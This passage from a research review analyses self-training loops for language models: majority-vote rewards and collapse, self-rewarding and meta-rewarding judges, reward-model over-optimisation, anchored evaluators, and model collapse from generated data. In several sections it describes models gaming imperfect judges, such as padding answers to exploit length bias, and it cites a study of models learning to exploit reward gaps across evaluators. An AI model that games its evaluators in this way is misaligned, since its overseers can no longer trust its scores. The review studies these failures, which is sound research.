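where δ is the size of the initial random tilt, a is the initial confidence, and F* is the maximum push. In Ding's simulations with λ = 0.1 and an initial preference of 62% for the leading answer, the threshold was about 536 problems. Doubling λ cut it to roughly a fifth. When the model started out more than 79% confident on every problem, it never collapsed at all. The 536 is close to the sizes at which real models failed, but this is no confirmation, because Ding chose the value of λ.

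He also tested the mechanism in a small neural network that compared two sums of three digits. The ordinary version collapsed more often when it trained on more problems or started out less certain. He then built a version in which swapping the two sums always reversed the answer, so the network couldn't drift towards one answer for all inputs. This version never collapsed, but collapse returned when he added a shared bias. This is good evidence that the mechanism causes collapse in a tiny network with two possible answers. However, predictions from the network's initial state matched the outcome in only 71% of cases, no more often than always predicting collapse would have.

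### Early leads and the cost of exploration

Ding's theory is about whether problems collapse together. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, ask which answer a particular question will settle on. When two answers are nearly tied, chance variation in the first few votes can put either one ahead, and the reward then widens the lead. If each answer has its own adjustable score and the training steps are small,

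P(runner-up wins) ≈ 1 − Φ(g / (σ√η)),

where g is the initial gap between the two scores, η is the step size, σ reflects the randomness of the votes, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An exact tie gives each answer a 50% chance. Smaller steps favour the initial leader, because more votes contribute before the outcome is settled.

In a real network, answers share weights, so lowering the probability of an unpopular answer can also lower that of a leading one. Hwang and colleagues estimated this effect before training three models on multiple-choice exam questions. They forecast the winning answers better than a statistical model fitted to the outcomes afterwards. They counted a question as decided once one answer reached 95% probability. In the runs that they kept training for 300 steps, none of the 1,792 decided questions later changed. An intervention to save a minority answer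 therefore has to come early.

One such intervention is exploration, which means any term in the reward or training objective that keeps probability spread over several answers. Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, calculate how strong it has to be. Below a lower threshold, the model always concentrates on one answer, and above an upper threshold it always stays spread out. In between, the result depends on the model's starting probabilities. When the reward is the probability that another sample agrees, and exploration pulls the model towards n equally likely answers, the thresholds are 1/n and n/(4(n − 1)), or 0.10 and 0.28 for ten answers.

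A bonus that favours rare answers can make a lone dissenting answer earn more than the majority answer. Take a bonus of −c·ln(s), where s is an answer's share of the samples for a problem. If 15 of 16 samples agree, each of the 15 earns 1 + c·ln(16/15), and the dissenter earns c·ln(16). The dissenter earns more when c·ln(15) exceeds 1, which requires c to be above 0.37. With G samples per problem, the threshold is 1/ln(G − 1). Many training methods divide each reward's distance from the group average by the group's standard deviation. If the bonus is added after that division, the dissenter earns more only with a coefficient two to three times as large, so a setting that works in one program may fail in another.

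Hwang and Hwang tested the bonus on a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model using MATH-500. It prevented collapse and raised pass@32, but it lowered pass@1 compared with plain majority voting. They also proved that exploration that treats all answers alike never changes their ranking. Such exploration can keep a correct minority answer available for a better checker to find, but it can't make it the majority answer.

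### Why wrong votes can still teach something

To explain how a model trained on majority votes can become more accurate than the original votes, Wilson and colleagues argue that a wrong vote on one problem has little influence because each update combines many problems. In batches of 64 to 128 problems, less than 1% of the change in the model's output on a problem came from that problem itself, and the rest came from the other problems in the batch.

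Whether wrong votes do damage then depends on whether their errors push the model in the same direction. Errors specific to individual problems partly cancel. When a batch grows a hundredfold, their sum grows only about tenfold, while the useful signal that the problems share eventually grows about a hundredfold. Errors that share a direction grow as fast as the signal, so a larger batch doesn't remove them.

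Wilson and colleagues tested this by corrupting true labels on a fixed set of answers and measuring the similarity between the resulting update and the one from correct labels. In one version they flipped labels at random, and in the other they flipped about as many by a single rule, marking the longest correct answers as wrong and the shortest incorrect ones as right. A similarity of 1 means the two updates point in the same direction, and a negative value means they partly oppose each other.

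| Labels flipped, approximately | Random flips | Flips by answer length |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

These figures include a correction for sampling noise, so some are slightly above 1. Majority votes behaved like the random flips, with a similarity between 1.00 and 1.01 on all five models tested. Self-certainty had a similarity of 0.90 on the model in the table, or 0.97 after a correction for answer length. It gives higher scores to confident writing on every problem, so its errors share a direction.

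In the first training batch of Qwen3-4B-Base, the model's majority answer was wrong on 76 problems. To a first approximation, the combined update still made correct answers more likely on 82% of them. Twenty steps later, the majority answer had become correct on 13 of 66 difficult test problems where it had been wrong, about three times as many as resampling alone would produce.

But the model still learned more from true answers. After 20 steps of training on majority votes, its single-attempt accuracy on MATH-500 had risen by 23.7 points, close to the 26.2 points with true answers. The accuracy of its majority answer over 64 attempts rose by only 2.6 points, compared with 9.9 points with true answers. Most of the gain from voting was therefore sharpening, as it was with self-checking. Some of the early improvement in such runs may also come from better formatting. He et al. cite an analysis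 that attributes the early gains to models learning to present their answers correctly.

Wilson and colleagues and Ding both attribute their results to shared weights, but Wilson and colleagues predict that errors cancel, while Ding predicts that they build up. The difference may depend on how long training runs. Over nine training steps, Wilson and colleagues found that errors added up slightly faster than independent errors would, which suggests a small common component. This could be the kind of bias that grows in Ding's model, though neither study traced a language model from the first small errors to collapse.

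### Keeping the training stable

The simplest remedy is to stop training when accuracy peaks. In Shafayat and colleagues' DAPO run, accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on every test set, so holding out 1% of the training problems, with their true answers, was enough to locate the peak. This works well, but the loop is no longer closed because it relies on those true answers.

Shafayat and colleagues also took all the votes once, from the original model, and kept those labels fixed. A model that gives the same answer to every problem then gets no reward on most of them, and training stayed stable with about the same accuracy. Wilson and colleagues found less value in the old labels, because votes from the original model were nearly as accurate as fresh ones but produced far less of the update that true answers would have given. However, Shafayat and colleagues compared accuracy over whole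 training runs, while Wilson and colleagues compared the updates themselves.

Another option is to train only on easy problems. Shafayat and colleagues kept the third of the DAPO problems on which the original model's votes agreed most, which they could identify without an answer key. Training on these problems made the model about as accurate as training on the full set with true answers, and it did not collapse in three passes. They caution that longer training might still cause a collapse. The reward was soon close to its maximum, so the model had little reward to gain by changing further.

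Co-rewarding, which He and colleagues list as Co-Reward, has the model answer both the original question and a paraphrase of it, and rewards an answer for matching the majority on each version. This reduces the reward for preferences caused by one wording. However, the worst solution, giving the same answer to every question, would still earn the full reward.

Rewarding variety across problems has a similar weakness. Ding added a bonus for keeping the two possible answers balanced over each batch. The bonus stopped his network from giving one answer to everything, but accuracy still fell to chance because the network sorted the inputs by a pattern unrelated to the task. Varied answers therefore don't prove that a loop is working properly.

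Training on majority votes has so far been safest with small test sets. In test-time training, the model trains on the unlabelled test problems before giving its final answers. When He et al. did this with 40 competition problems, accuracy rose and then held steady on both those problems and a separate contest. When Shafayat et al. used 30 problems, the model settled on a single answer for nearly every problem. All samples for a problem then received the same reward, so training effectively stopped on its own.

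Even wrong majority votes did little harm at this scale. He et al. picked 32 problems on which almost every initial majority was wrong, and training on them still improved accuracy on other problems. However, Shafayat et al. found that test-time training gave only a limited improvement over taking a majority vote from the untrained model, which requires no training compute.

### When votes can stand in for true answers

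The limit of 128 to 512 problems applies to one small model on one difficult dataset. Shafayat and colleagues' larger, specialised model trained without collapsing for ten passes on 919 AIME problems and for three passes on about 5,800 easy DAPO problems. Ding's theory predicts this pattern, since a shared habit has less time to spread when the model is already confident on most problems. Confidence only helps accuracy if the model's confident answers are usually right, which is more likely in subjects the model knows well.

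Rahman and colleagues showed that developers can create this condition. Training on majority votes did not improve the standard instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.2 3B. It produced modest gains when they started from the base version and first trained it on 43,500 mathematics problems with full written reasoning. Adding 52 billion tokens of mathematical text before that step made the gains much larger. Training on the same problems with only their final solutions did not help. Voting removes the need for an answer key in the loop, but here it worked only after the model had trained on a large amount of outside data.

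He et al. propose a short trial run to test whether a model is ready for training. Their "model collapse step" is the training step at which fewer than 1% of the vote-based rewards match the true ones. This failure happens within a single run, unlike the model collapse that builds up over successive models. Across seven models, those that collapsed later gained more from ordinary training on true answers, and the trial used 5.6 times fewer tokens than that training. The test requires true answers to check the rewards, although the paper describes it as label-free. The evidence is also thin, because three of the models collapsed by step 22 and the other four after step 110, so the ranking depends largely on the difference between two groups.

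Run length explains much of the remaining disagreement. Wilson and colleagues' favourable results come from 20 steps of 256 problems each, about 5,100 in total, while Shafayat and colleagues' DAPO run peaked after 6,400 to 9,600 problems. The comparison is rough because the models and step sizes differ. However, Wilson and colleagues also report that entropy in their voting run rose sharply after step 15, and they did not study what happened next.

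## Loops that revise their own judge or reward

A judge that can rank weak answers may be unable to rank strong ones, and a model that trains against the same judge for long enough can learn its weaknesses. Some developers therefore let the evaluator change with the model. Yang and colleagues add that fixed benchmarks soon go out of date and that human evaluation can't keep pace with a growing system. But a new judge may inherit the old one's mistakes.

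### One round of self-rewarding training

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) used one model, Llama 2 70B, to write answers and judge them. They first trained it on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of judging. To make the judging examples, they had a model write evaluations and kept those that agreed with human rankings.

At the start of each round, a separate frozen model writes new prompts. The model in training writes four answers to each prompt and scores every answer three times on a five-point scale. The software averages each answer's scores and pairs the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one. The model then trains on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), the method Qi and colleagues used. The first round used 3,964 pairs and the second 6,942.

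Suppose the judge adds 0.3 points for every extra 1,000 characters. A concise answer deserves 4.0 points and gets 4.0. A padded version, 1,000 characters longer, deserves 3.8 but gets 4.1, so it wins the comparison and training makes padding more likely. Averaging three scores doesn't help, because all three are biased toward length. The same weights produce the next round's scores, so the update also changes the judge, but nothing in the new pairs corrects this bias.

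Yuan and colleagues measured the quality of the answers with AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with GPT-4 Turbo's on the same 805 prompts. They measured the judge by how often it ranked two answers in the same order as people had.

| Model | Win rate | Judge's agreement with people | Average answer length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| After training on human data | 9.9% | 78.7% | 1,092 |
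| After one self-rewarding round | 15.4% | 80.4% | 1,552 |
| After two self-rewarding rounds | 20.4% | 81.7% | 2,552 |

The win rate doubled, but so did answer length, and the GPT-4 evaluator may also favour long answers. In blind comparisons on 50 prompts, the researchers themselves increasingly preferred the later models. This supports a real gain, but the comparisons did not separate it from the effect of length.

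Most of the judge's improvement came from the human-ranked judging examples, which had raised its agreement with people from 65.1% to 78.7%. The two self-rewarding rounds added three points, a small change on a test set of 541 examples. The wording of the judge's instructions had a much larger effect than either. A different five-point scoring prompt lowered the agreement of the model without judging examples from 65.1% to 26.6%.

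Some other abilities declined between the first and last rows of the table. Accuracy fell from 57.5% to 53.1% on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and from 35.5% to 31.9% on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge. Win rates on mathematics and logical reasoning barely improved. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) also describes the earlier methods as weak in mathematics and proposes judging each step of a solution instead of the whole answer.

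A simplified version of the loop shows how a reward that changes with the model can speed up sharpening. In the model set out in *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026), an answer's reward is its log-probability under the latest model. If each update fits this reward exactly and the penalty for moving away from the latest model has weight β, the ratio between the probabilities of two answers y and y′ becomes

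p_new(y) / p_new(y′) = [p(y) / p(y′)]^(1 + 1/β).

With β = 1, every round squares the ratio between two answers' probabilities. An answer that starts out twice as likely as another is 4 times as likely after one round, 16 times after two and 256 times after three. With a majority-vote reward and the same β, it would be about 40 times as likely after three rounds. A judge that writes out an evaluation may not behave this way, but it will to the extent that it scores familiar answers higher.

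### Training the judge on its own judgements

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) tests whether training the judge directly prevents the gains from levelling off. Llama-3-8B-Instruct takes on a third role as meta-judge, comparing two judgements of the same answer and picking the more accurate one.

Each round uses 5,000 prompts. The model writes seven answers to each prompt and judges each answer 11 times. For each prompt, the software selects the answer whose scores varied most, since the judge was least certain about it. The meta-judge then compares the judgements of that answer in pairs, in both orders to offset any preference for the first position. The software uses the results to compute an Elo rating for each judgement, as in chess, and DPO trains the judge to favour the highest-rated judgement over the lowest-rated one. This takes up to 385,000 judgements and 550,000 comparisons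 per round.

If the meta-judge picks a mistaken judgement because the reasoning sounds thorough, the next judge is trained on that mistake. The meta-judge shares its weights with the judge, so the two are likely to miss the same errors. In the experiment, the meta-judge also favoured longer judgements, and the researchers had to discard pairs in which the preferred one was too long.

They also controlled the length of the answers. The software chose the shortest answer with nearly the top score as the winner and the longest with nearly the bottom score as the loser. If scores run from 1 to 5 and "nearly" means within a quarter of that range, the winner is the shortest answer with at least 4 points and the loser is the longest with at most 2. Average length stayed close to 2,000 characters. The rule works because people already knew about the bias, so it would not catch a preference that nobody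 had noticed.

The comparison run used self-rewarding with the same length control. These win rates include a statistical correction for answer length.

| Round | Self-rewarding | Meta-rewarding |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 25.47% | 25.47% |
| 1 | 26.93% | 27.85% |
| 2 | 30.38% | 32.66% |
| 3 | 34.87% | 35.45% |
| 4 | 35.49% | 39.44% |

Self-rewarding nearly stalled in the fourth round, gaining only 0.6 points. Meta-rewarding gained four points in that round, but its lead had been only 0.6 points one round earlier, so the case for the meta-judge depends heavily on the last measurement. The researchers trained the judge only in the first two rounds, and meta-rewarding's fourth-round gain may be a delayed benefit of that training. Four rounds are too few to show whether the improvement would have continued.

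### How optimising against a judge can backfire

The length problem is an example of over-optimisation, in which a model keeps raising its score from an imperfect judge until the quality of its answers falls. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured this at OpenAI. Because human labels were too expensive, the study used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. It trained smaller proxy reward models on the gold model's preferences, then optimised answers against the proxies while tracking the gold score.

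Their simpler method was best-of-n sampling, in which a model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. One question was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 samples, the proxy picked "A sponge". With 100, it picked an answer about a tornado, which had a higher proxy score but a much lower gold score. With 30,000, it picked an answer about a pothole, which the gold model rated above the sponge. Results on single questions are therefore noisy, and the gold model is not always a good stand-in for human judgement.

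The averages were more regular. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, the gold reward R follows

R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n, and

R = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning,

where α and β are constants fitted separately for each method, and this β is unrelated to the penalty weight above. R starts at zero for the original model. To find the peak, set the slope to zero. For best-of-n,

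α − 2βd = 0, so d = α/(2β) and R = α²/(4β).

For reinforcement learning,

α − β log d − β = 0, so d = e^(α/β − 1) and R = βd.

In best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, which links the curve to compute. If α = 1 and β = 0.2, for example, the reward peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5, which takes about 1,400 samples per question. But 16 samples already give 0.99, so most of the compute used to reach the peak goes to the last fifth of the gain. Going on to 60,000 samples lowers the reward to 1.16, even though the proxy's score would keep rising.

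Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. If longer answers in the training data were usually better, for instance, a proxy can learn to reward length without limit. Random noise in the proxy has a milder effect: in their simplest model, if the noise varies as much as true quality does, only half the apparent gain is real, but true quality never falls. A KL penalty acted like stopping early and didn't raise the gold reward available at a given KL distance.

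More labels helped only above about 2,000 comparisons; below that, the proxies were barely better than chance. Training on four times as many distinct comparisons improved the gold reward substantially, but training four times on the same 2,000 made no difference.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods such as DPO, which the self-rewarding experiments use. Correcting for length did not stop the over-optimisation and may have made it worse, so a steady average length is weak evidence that a self-rewarding loop is safe. Two 2026 experiments described earlier support the distinction between noise and bias, though neither refit the 2022 curves. Random errors in Rad and colleagues' rewards only slowed learning, while a one-sided error in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* steadily moved the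 model away from the intended behaviour.

Gao and colleagues also calculated what happens if developers retrain the reward model on fresh human feedback during the run. If the distance d is split into k equal stages and the constants α and β stay the same, the final reward rises by βd log k. With α = 1 and β = 0.4, a reinforcement-learning run without retraining peaks at a reward of 1.8 and loses all its gains by d = 12.2. With one retraining at the halfway point, the reward at d = 12.2 would be 3.4.

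They did not test this prediction, and the prediction assumes new labels at every stage. A judge that learns from its own judgements gets no new labels, so the formula gives no reason to expect the same benefit. The formula's constants may also change. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2026 study in which models learned a general skill of exploiting gaps in a reward, then adapted it to a new evaluator.

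### Testing each new judge against known answers

The Red Queen Gödel Machine tests its changing judge on an anchor, a fixed set of examples with known correct verdicts, to keep it from drifting. The system leaves the model's weights unchanged and searches over scaffolds. Each candidate scaffold contains code and prompts for a worker, such as a programmer or writer, and for a judge, such as a code reviewer. Another agent edits the code and prompts to produce new candidates.

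During each stretch of the search, called an epoch, one frozen evaluator scores all the workers. At the end of the epoch, the software compares it with its challengers on the anchor. To avoid promoting a lucky challenger, it ranks evaluators by a cautious estimate, the 5th percentile of a Beta(1 + S, 1 + F) distribution, where S and F are the numbers of right and wrong verdicts. A challenger with five right out of five gets an estimate of about 0.61, so it does not replace an evaluator with 80 right out of 100, which gets about 0.73. After a replacement, the software erases the scores that depended on the old evaluator, since mixing them with the new ones would compare workers by different standards.

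Iacob and colleagues compared this with a search that keeps its evaluator fixed. On DeepSWE, a set of software-engineering tasks, their best programmer agent, which used GPT-6 Astra at low reasoning effort, passed 82.1% of the 28 held-out tasks. The fixed-evaluator search passed 75.0%, a difference of only two tasks.

The new evaluators probably explain little of that difference. The search replaced its code reviewer 11 times, but it found the best programmer agent after the third replacement, and every reviewer before the last one accepted nearly all patches. On 337 patches that both the final reviewer and an earlier one had judged, the earlier reviewers accepted 89% of the working patches and 85% of the failing ones, while the final reviewer accepted 47% and 19%. The ratio between the two rates, which determines how much a filter helps, rose from about 1.05 to 2.5. Anchoring therefore produced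 a much better reviewer, but it rejected more than half of the working patches. The programmer's advantage more likely came from the 83% of accepted code edits that changed either code the programmer and reviewer share or both roles at once.

The clearest case of score inflation came from a paper-writing task. In one test, Iacob and colleagues kept the reviewer fixed, and the writer ended with all 75 of its validation papers accepted, while only half of the human-written papers in the anchor had been. The score could then no longer distinguish better writers from worse ones. In the main experiment, a panel of four automated reviewers accepted 38.8% of the papers by the writer from the changing-evaluator search and 21.8% of those by the writer from the fixed-evaluator search, at similar cost. No human experts judged the papers, and the panel included a reviewer from each search, although all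 four reviewers scored the changing-evaluator writer higher.

For mathematical proofs, the advantage of the best prover from the search depends on the grader. With the grader that had evolved alongside it, the prover averaged 4.33 points out of 7, compared with 4.07 for an existing hand-designed system. Without that grader, the prover averaged 4.03 and the hand-designed system 4.08.

### What the anchor costs

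The anchors are small. For paper reviewing, Iacob and colleagues used 300 human accept-or-reject decisions, 100 each for guiding edits, selecting evaluators and final testing. For proof grading, they used 300 human-graded proofs, split the same way. For DeepSWE, they needed no new human labels because the benchmark's tests had already shown which patches worked. They took one passing and one failing patch from each of 113 tasks. This approach can need fewer human labels than training a reward model, because the labels are only used to choose between evaluators built on a model that can already read papers and proofs.

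But a small anchor limits how long the evaluator can keep improving. If N examples count equally and the software scores every evaluator on all of them, each replacement must get at least one more example right, so there can be at most N replacements. A search that tries many evaluators will also tend to promote some that scored well by chance, since at 80% accuracy, a score on 100 examples has a standard error of four percentage points. On the final test papers, the best reviewer from the changing-evaluator search was right 84% of the time, while the one from the fixed-evaluator search was right 88% of the time.

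The anchor also limits evaluators to the distinctions its labels capture. Iacob and colleagues acknowledge that a good anchor confines evaluators to its own decision boundary, and that a weak or biased one lets them drift. Chen and colleagues define open-ended self-improvement as having no such fixed external standard, and nearly all the papers they surveyed study bounded self-improvement instead.

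Anchoring therefore shifts the feedback bottleneck from judging every new output to supplying a test set that still represents those outputs as the system changes. In the paper-writing experiment, the anchor contained only human-written papers, and the reviewer from the fixed-evaluator search accepted AI-written papers 1.4 to 1.9 times as often as human-written ones. Iacob and colleagues responded by collecting the AI-written papers that a replaced reviewer had accepted and rewarding its successors for rejecting them. The resulting reviewer accepted human and AI papers at similar rates, but its accuracy on human papers fell to 80%. The reward counted every rejection of those AI papers as correct, although no person had judged them. Without human verdicts on a sample of them, we can't tell from the similar acceptance rates whether the new reviewer is fairer or just harsher.

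## Training on generated data, and the supply of human data

Human examples matter for training models as well as for testing evaluators. A loop that trains on its own outputs dilutes or replaces human-written text with model-written text. Over many rounds, this can cause model collapse, the loss of variety and accuracy in successive models. Whether it does depends largely on what happens to the old data and who checks the new data.

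### Model collapse in a bell curve

The simplest example has a "model" with only two adjustable numbers, the mean and variance of a normal distribution (the bell curve). In each round, a program draws n samples from the latest model, discards all earlier data, and fits a new normal distribution by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the mean and variance that make the samples most probable. The new variance is

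σ²_new = (1/n) Σ (xᵢ − x̄)²,

where x̄ is the average of the samples. Because x̄ comes from those same samples, it sits slightly closer to them than the true mean does, so the estimate is slightly too low on average:

E[σ²_new] = (1 − 1/n) σ².

With n = 100, each round multiplies the expected variance by 0.99, so after 100 rounds it is about 37% of the original (0.99¹⁰⁰). The mean also drifts, because no batch of samples is perfectly centred. After 100 rounds, it is typically about 0.8 original standard deviations from where it started.

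Rare values are affected most. Once the variance has fallen to 37% of its original level, a value three original standard deviations from the mean is nearly five current standard deviations away. If the mean hasn't moved, the share of samples at least that extreme falls from about 1 in 370 to about 1 in 1.4 million.

The 37% is an average over many imaginary runs, and a few runs with high variance raise it. A typical run keeps only about 13% of the original variance. Dividing by n − 1 instead of n corrects the average, but a typical run still keeps only about 36%. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) therefore argues that averages are a poor guide for developers of large language models, who can afford only one run.

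Larger samples slow the decline. With 10,000 samples per round, 99% of the expected variance would remain after 100 rounds. But developers usually sample text with settings that favour likely words, which narrows the output however many samples they take. *FORTIFAI* (Zibakhsh Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues, 2025) represents this bias by a factor λ that shrinks the spread every round. If biased sampling multiplies the variance by 0.9 each round, 35% remains after ten rounds.

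### Three sources of error

Finite sampling is the only source of error in the bell-curve example. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, list two more that build up over the rounds. One is a limited model class. For example, a single bell curve fitted to data with two peaks produces many samples in the gap between them, so the next model is trained on data in which those values are common. The other is imperfect training, which leaves a model with a worse fit than it could have reached. Xie and Hu take this list from Shumailov and colleagues, whom *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) credits with first formalising model collapse.

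More samples reduce the first kind of error but not the other two. A more flexible model can represent more kinds of data, but it can also fit the random noise in its samples more closely.

In language, the rare values are uncommon words, facts and styles. A word that makes up 1% of a model's output has a 37% chance of not appearing in 100 samples. If it doesn't appear, a new model that copies the frequencies in those samples will give it a probability of zero, and the word can never return. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) proves that in a simple statistical model of language, training only on generated data always leads to collapse, where one outcome eventually has all the probability. Each outcome's chance of being the one that remains equals its original probability.

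The damage from training on generated data may not show up in the variance of a model's output. Shi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at Model Collapse*, trained a series of image generators, the first on 32,768 real photographs and each later one on the previous generator's pictures. The early generators produced new images, but the later ones mostly copied their training images. The overall variance of the pictures stayed fairly stable even as they bunched into tight clusters. Starting with more photographs delayed the copying, and with only 1,024 it began in the first round.

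### Replacing old data or adding to it

These examples throw away the old data after each round. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared this with keeping it. They analysed linear regression, in which a model predicts a number from d input features. The first model trains on T examples with true labels, which include random noise of variance σ². Each later model trains on T new labels from the previous model, with fresh noise of the same size. If the new labels replace the old ones, the expected error of the nth model is

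E_replace = σ²d/(T − d − 1) · n,

which grows without limit. If the labels accumulate, it is

E_accumulate = σ²d/(T − d − 1) · (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) ≤ σ²d/(T − d − 1) · π²/6.

If each round's generated data replaces the earlier data, every round adds the same amount of squared error. If the data accumulates instead, the labels from round i make up only 1/i of the data when they are added, so their noise shifts the model by 1/i as much and adds 1/i² as much squared error. The total therefore never exceeds π²/6 (about 1.64) times the first model's error, however many rounds are run.

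Accumulation also gives later models more data, which could explain the benefit on its own. Gerstgrasser and colleagues therefore considered a version that discards the old labels but generates a larger batch each round, to match the amount of data under accumulation. The error then grows slowly, roughly as log n, but without limit.

The table gives the expected errors for d = 10, T = 111 and σ² = 1. The last column shows the error if all the accumulated examples had true labels.

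| Models trained | Replace | Replace with growing batches | Accumulate | True labels only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 10 | 1.000 | 0.293 | 0.155 | 0.009 |
| 100 | 10.000 | 0.519 | 0.163 | 0.0009 |

Accumulating data keeps the error small but never brings it below the first model's 0.100. A developer who can't tell good labels from bad ones would do better to stop after the first model.

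Experiments with small language models of 9 to 125 million weights, trained on a set of simple children's stories called TinyStories, showed the same pattern. Replacing the earlier data with generated stories made the models worse at predicting unseen stories, while adding generated stories to the earlier data left them as good or slightly better. The improvement may partly reflect longer training, since the accumulated datasets were larger. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the original stories, which are probably easier for a small model to imitate than human text.

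The results for images were less favourable. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained a generator on photographs of faces, accumulation slowed the decline without stopping it. The generated faces still varied in major features such as gender but lost details such as glasses.

Accumulation also takes more compute. If each model trains once on all the data so far, ten rounds process 55 batches instead of 10. Some researchers limit the compute by training on a fixed-size sample of the accumulated data. Shi and colleagues found that their image generators still drifted towards copying with this method.

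### Whether accumulation prevents collapse

The dispute is partly about how to define collapse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues count a loop as collapsing only if its error grows without limit. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) instead defines collapse as error much larger than it would be with the same amount of natural data. By that definition, the accumulating loop in the table collapses, because its error after ten rounds is 17 times the error with true labels.

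Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, asked whether a large enough dataset can drown out the generated part of it. Their answer for linear regression is no, unless the generated share shrinks towards zero. Let w₁ be the true relationship between inputs and labels, w₂ the slightly wrong relationship in the generated data, and p₂ the generated share. With unlimited data, the model settles on the weighted average

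(1 − p₂)w₁ + p₂w₂ = w₁ + p₂(w₂ − w₁).

It is therefore off by p₂(w₂ − w₁), and its squared error has a floor of about

ζ ≈ p₂² · tr Δ,

where tr Δ is the average squared distance between w₁ and w₂.

Dohmatob and colleagues emphasise that even 1% of generated data can cause this kind of collapse, by which they mean that error reaches a floor and adding data stops helping. With a 1% share, the floor is one ten-thousandth of the error from purely generated data, and with a 50% share it is a quarter, so a small share limits only models that are already very accurate. The researchers also find that poor generated data generally harms larger models more, although this can reverse once a model has more parameters than training examples.

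The two analyses are compatible. Dohmatob and colleagues hold the quality of the generated data fixed while the dataset grows. In Gerstgrasser and colleagues' loop, the quality depends on the first model, so more true labels at the start lower the error of every later model. Neither analysis implies that adding unfiltered generated data will improve a model.

Accumulation can also fail when an early step permanently discards information. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data*, studied methods that choose a few relevant variables from thousands before fitting a model. Model-generated labels can change which variables look relevant, and the final model can't use a variable dropped at this step. Accumulated data prevents the problem only if the relevant variables still rank above the irrelevant ones in the combined data, because if the ranking has reversed,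 more data reinforces the wrong selection.

*Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) objects that researchers often ignore how long collapse takes. In its simple model, the number of rounds needed to collapse to a single outcome is proportional to the number of samples per round. With a billion samples per round, total collapse would take something like a billion rounds, so the paper concludes that it poses virtually no present threat, if the model is taken at face value. But rare outcomes disappear much sooner. With 100 equally likely words and 100 samples per round, about 37 of the words would be gone after the first round.

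Results from large-scale pre-training are somewhat reassuring, but they cover only one round of training on generated data. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) found that mixing natural text with text rephrased by a model did not reduce performance, but that adding textbook-style material written by a model often did, even when most of the mixture was natural text. One plausible reason is that a rephrased page keeps its human author's content, while a generated textbook contains only what the model can supply.

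Developers can also change how the model learns from mixed data. Zibakhsh Shabgahi and colleagues noticed that a model assigns unusually high probabilities to words in its own text. Their training method ignores any word the model already assigns a probability above a threshold, such as 0.9, so training concentrates on less predictable words. They tested it over six rounds, regenerating all the earlier text and adding a new batch of human text each time, so the human share fell from 100% to about a sixth. Models trained this way could be trained on over 2.3 times as much generated data before their performance broke down. The method delays the breakdown, and its threshold has to be chosen carefully. In a bell-curve simulation, a threshold of 0.85 slowed the loss of variance, but 0.80 could make the variance grow out of control.

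### What filtering adds

Discarding bad outputs before training adds new information if the verifier draws on knowledge the model lacks. The model's generation-verification gap limits how much its own checks can help. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) analyzes the effect of using an outside verifier that is useful but imperfect.

They again use linear regression. The true parameters are θ*, and the verifier's beliefs centre on θ_c. The verifier accepts a generated example (x, y) if

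|y − xᵀθ_c| ≤ r‖x‖ + σ_c,

where a smaller r makes it stricter and σ_c allows for ordinary noise. It only answers yes or no and never reveals θ_c. Filtering removes examples that stray far from the verifier's beliefs, which makes the next model less erratic but pulls it towards any mistake in those beliefs. A round improves the model if the first effect outweighs the second.

Over many rounds, the pull wins. Yi and colleagues show that

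E‖θₖ − θ_c‖² ≤ ρ²ᵏ · E‖θ₀ − θ_c‖² + sampling noise,

where θₖ is the model after k rounds and ρ is less than 1. If the number of accepted examples keeps growing, the noise vanishes and the model converges on θ_c, whether or not θ_c is correct. A stricter verifier gets it there faster without changing the destination.

A one-number version shows how early gains can reverse. The true value is 10, the verifier's centre is 10.5, the model starts at 8, and each round halves the model's distance to the verifier's centre. The model moves to 9.25, 9.88, 10.19 and 10.34, and eventually to 10.5. Its error falls from 2 to about 0.12 after two rounds, then rises to 0.5. A model that started at 13 would also end with an error of 0.5, but its error would fall in every round. The verifier's verdicts alone would show steady progress in both cases.

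Yi and colleagues tested the theory on handwritten digits. They first trained an image generator on 500 real images, then retrained it 40 times on its own output, keeping the 10% of images for each digit that a verifier rated most realistic. They scored quality with FID, a distance from real images, so lower is better. With a verifier trained on 60,000 real images, the generator improved quickly and then levelled off, with a best score of 21.17. With weaker verifiers, it levelled off earlier or got worse, and with no filter the images deteriorated badly.

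A generator trained directly on the 60,000 images scored 17.56. Filtering with the verifier therefore conveyed much of the information in those images, but less than direct training did, and it required generating ten images for every one kept. Filtering makes most sense when developers have a verifier but not the data used to train it, or when the verifier is a person or a program.

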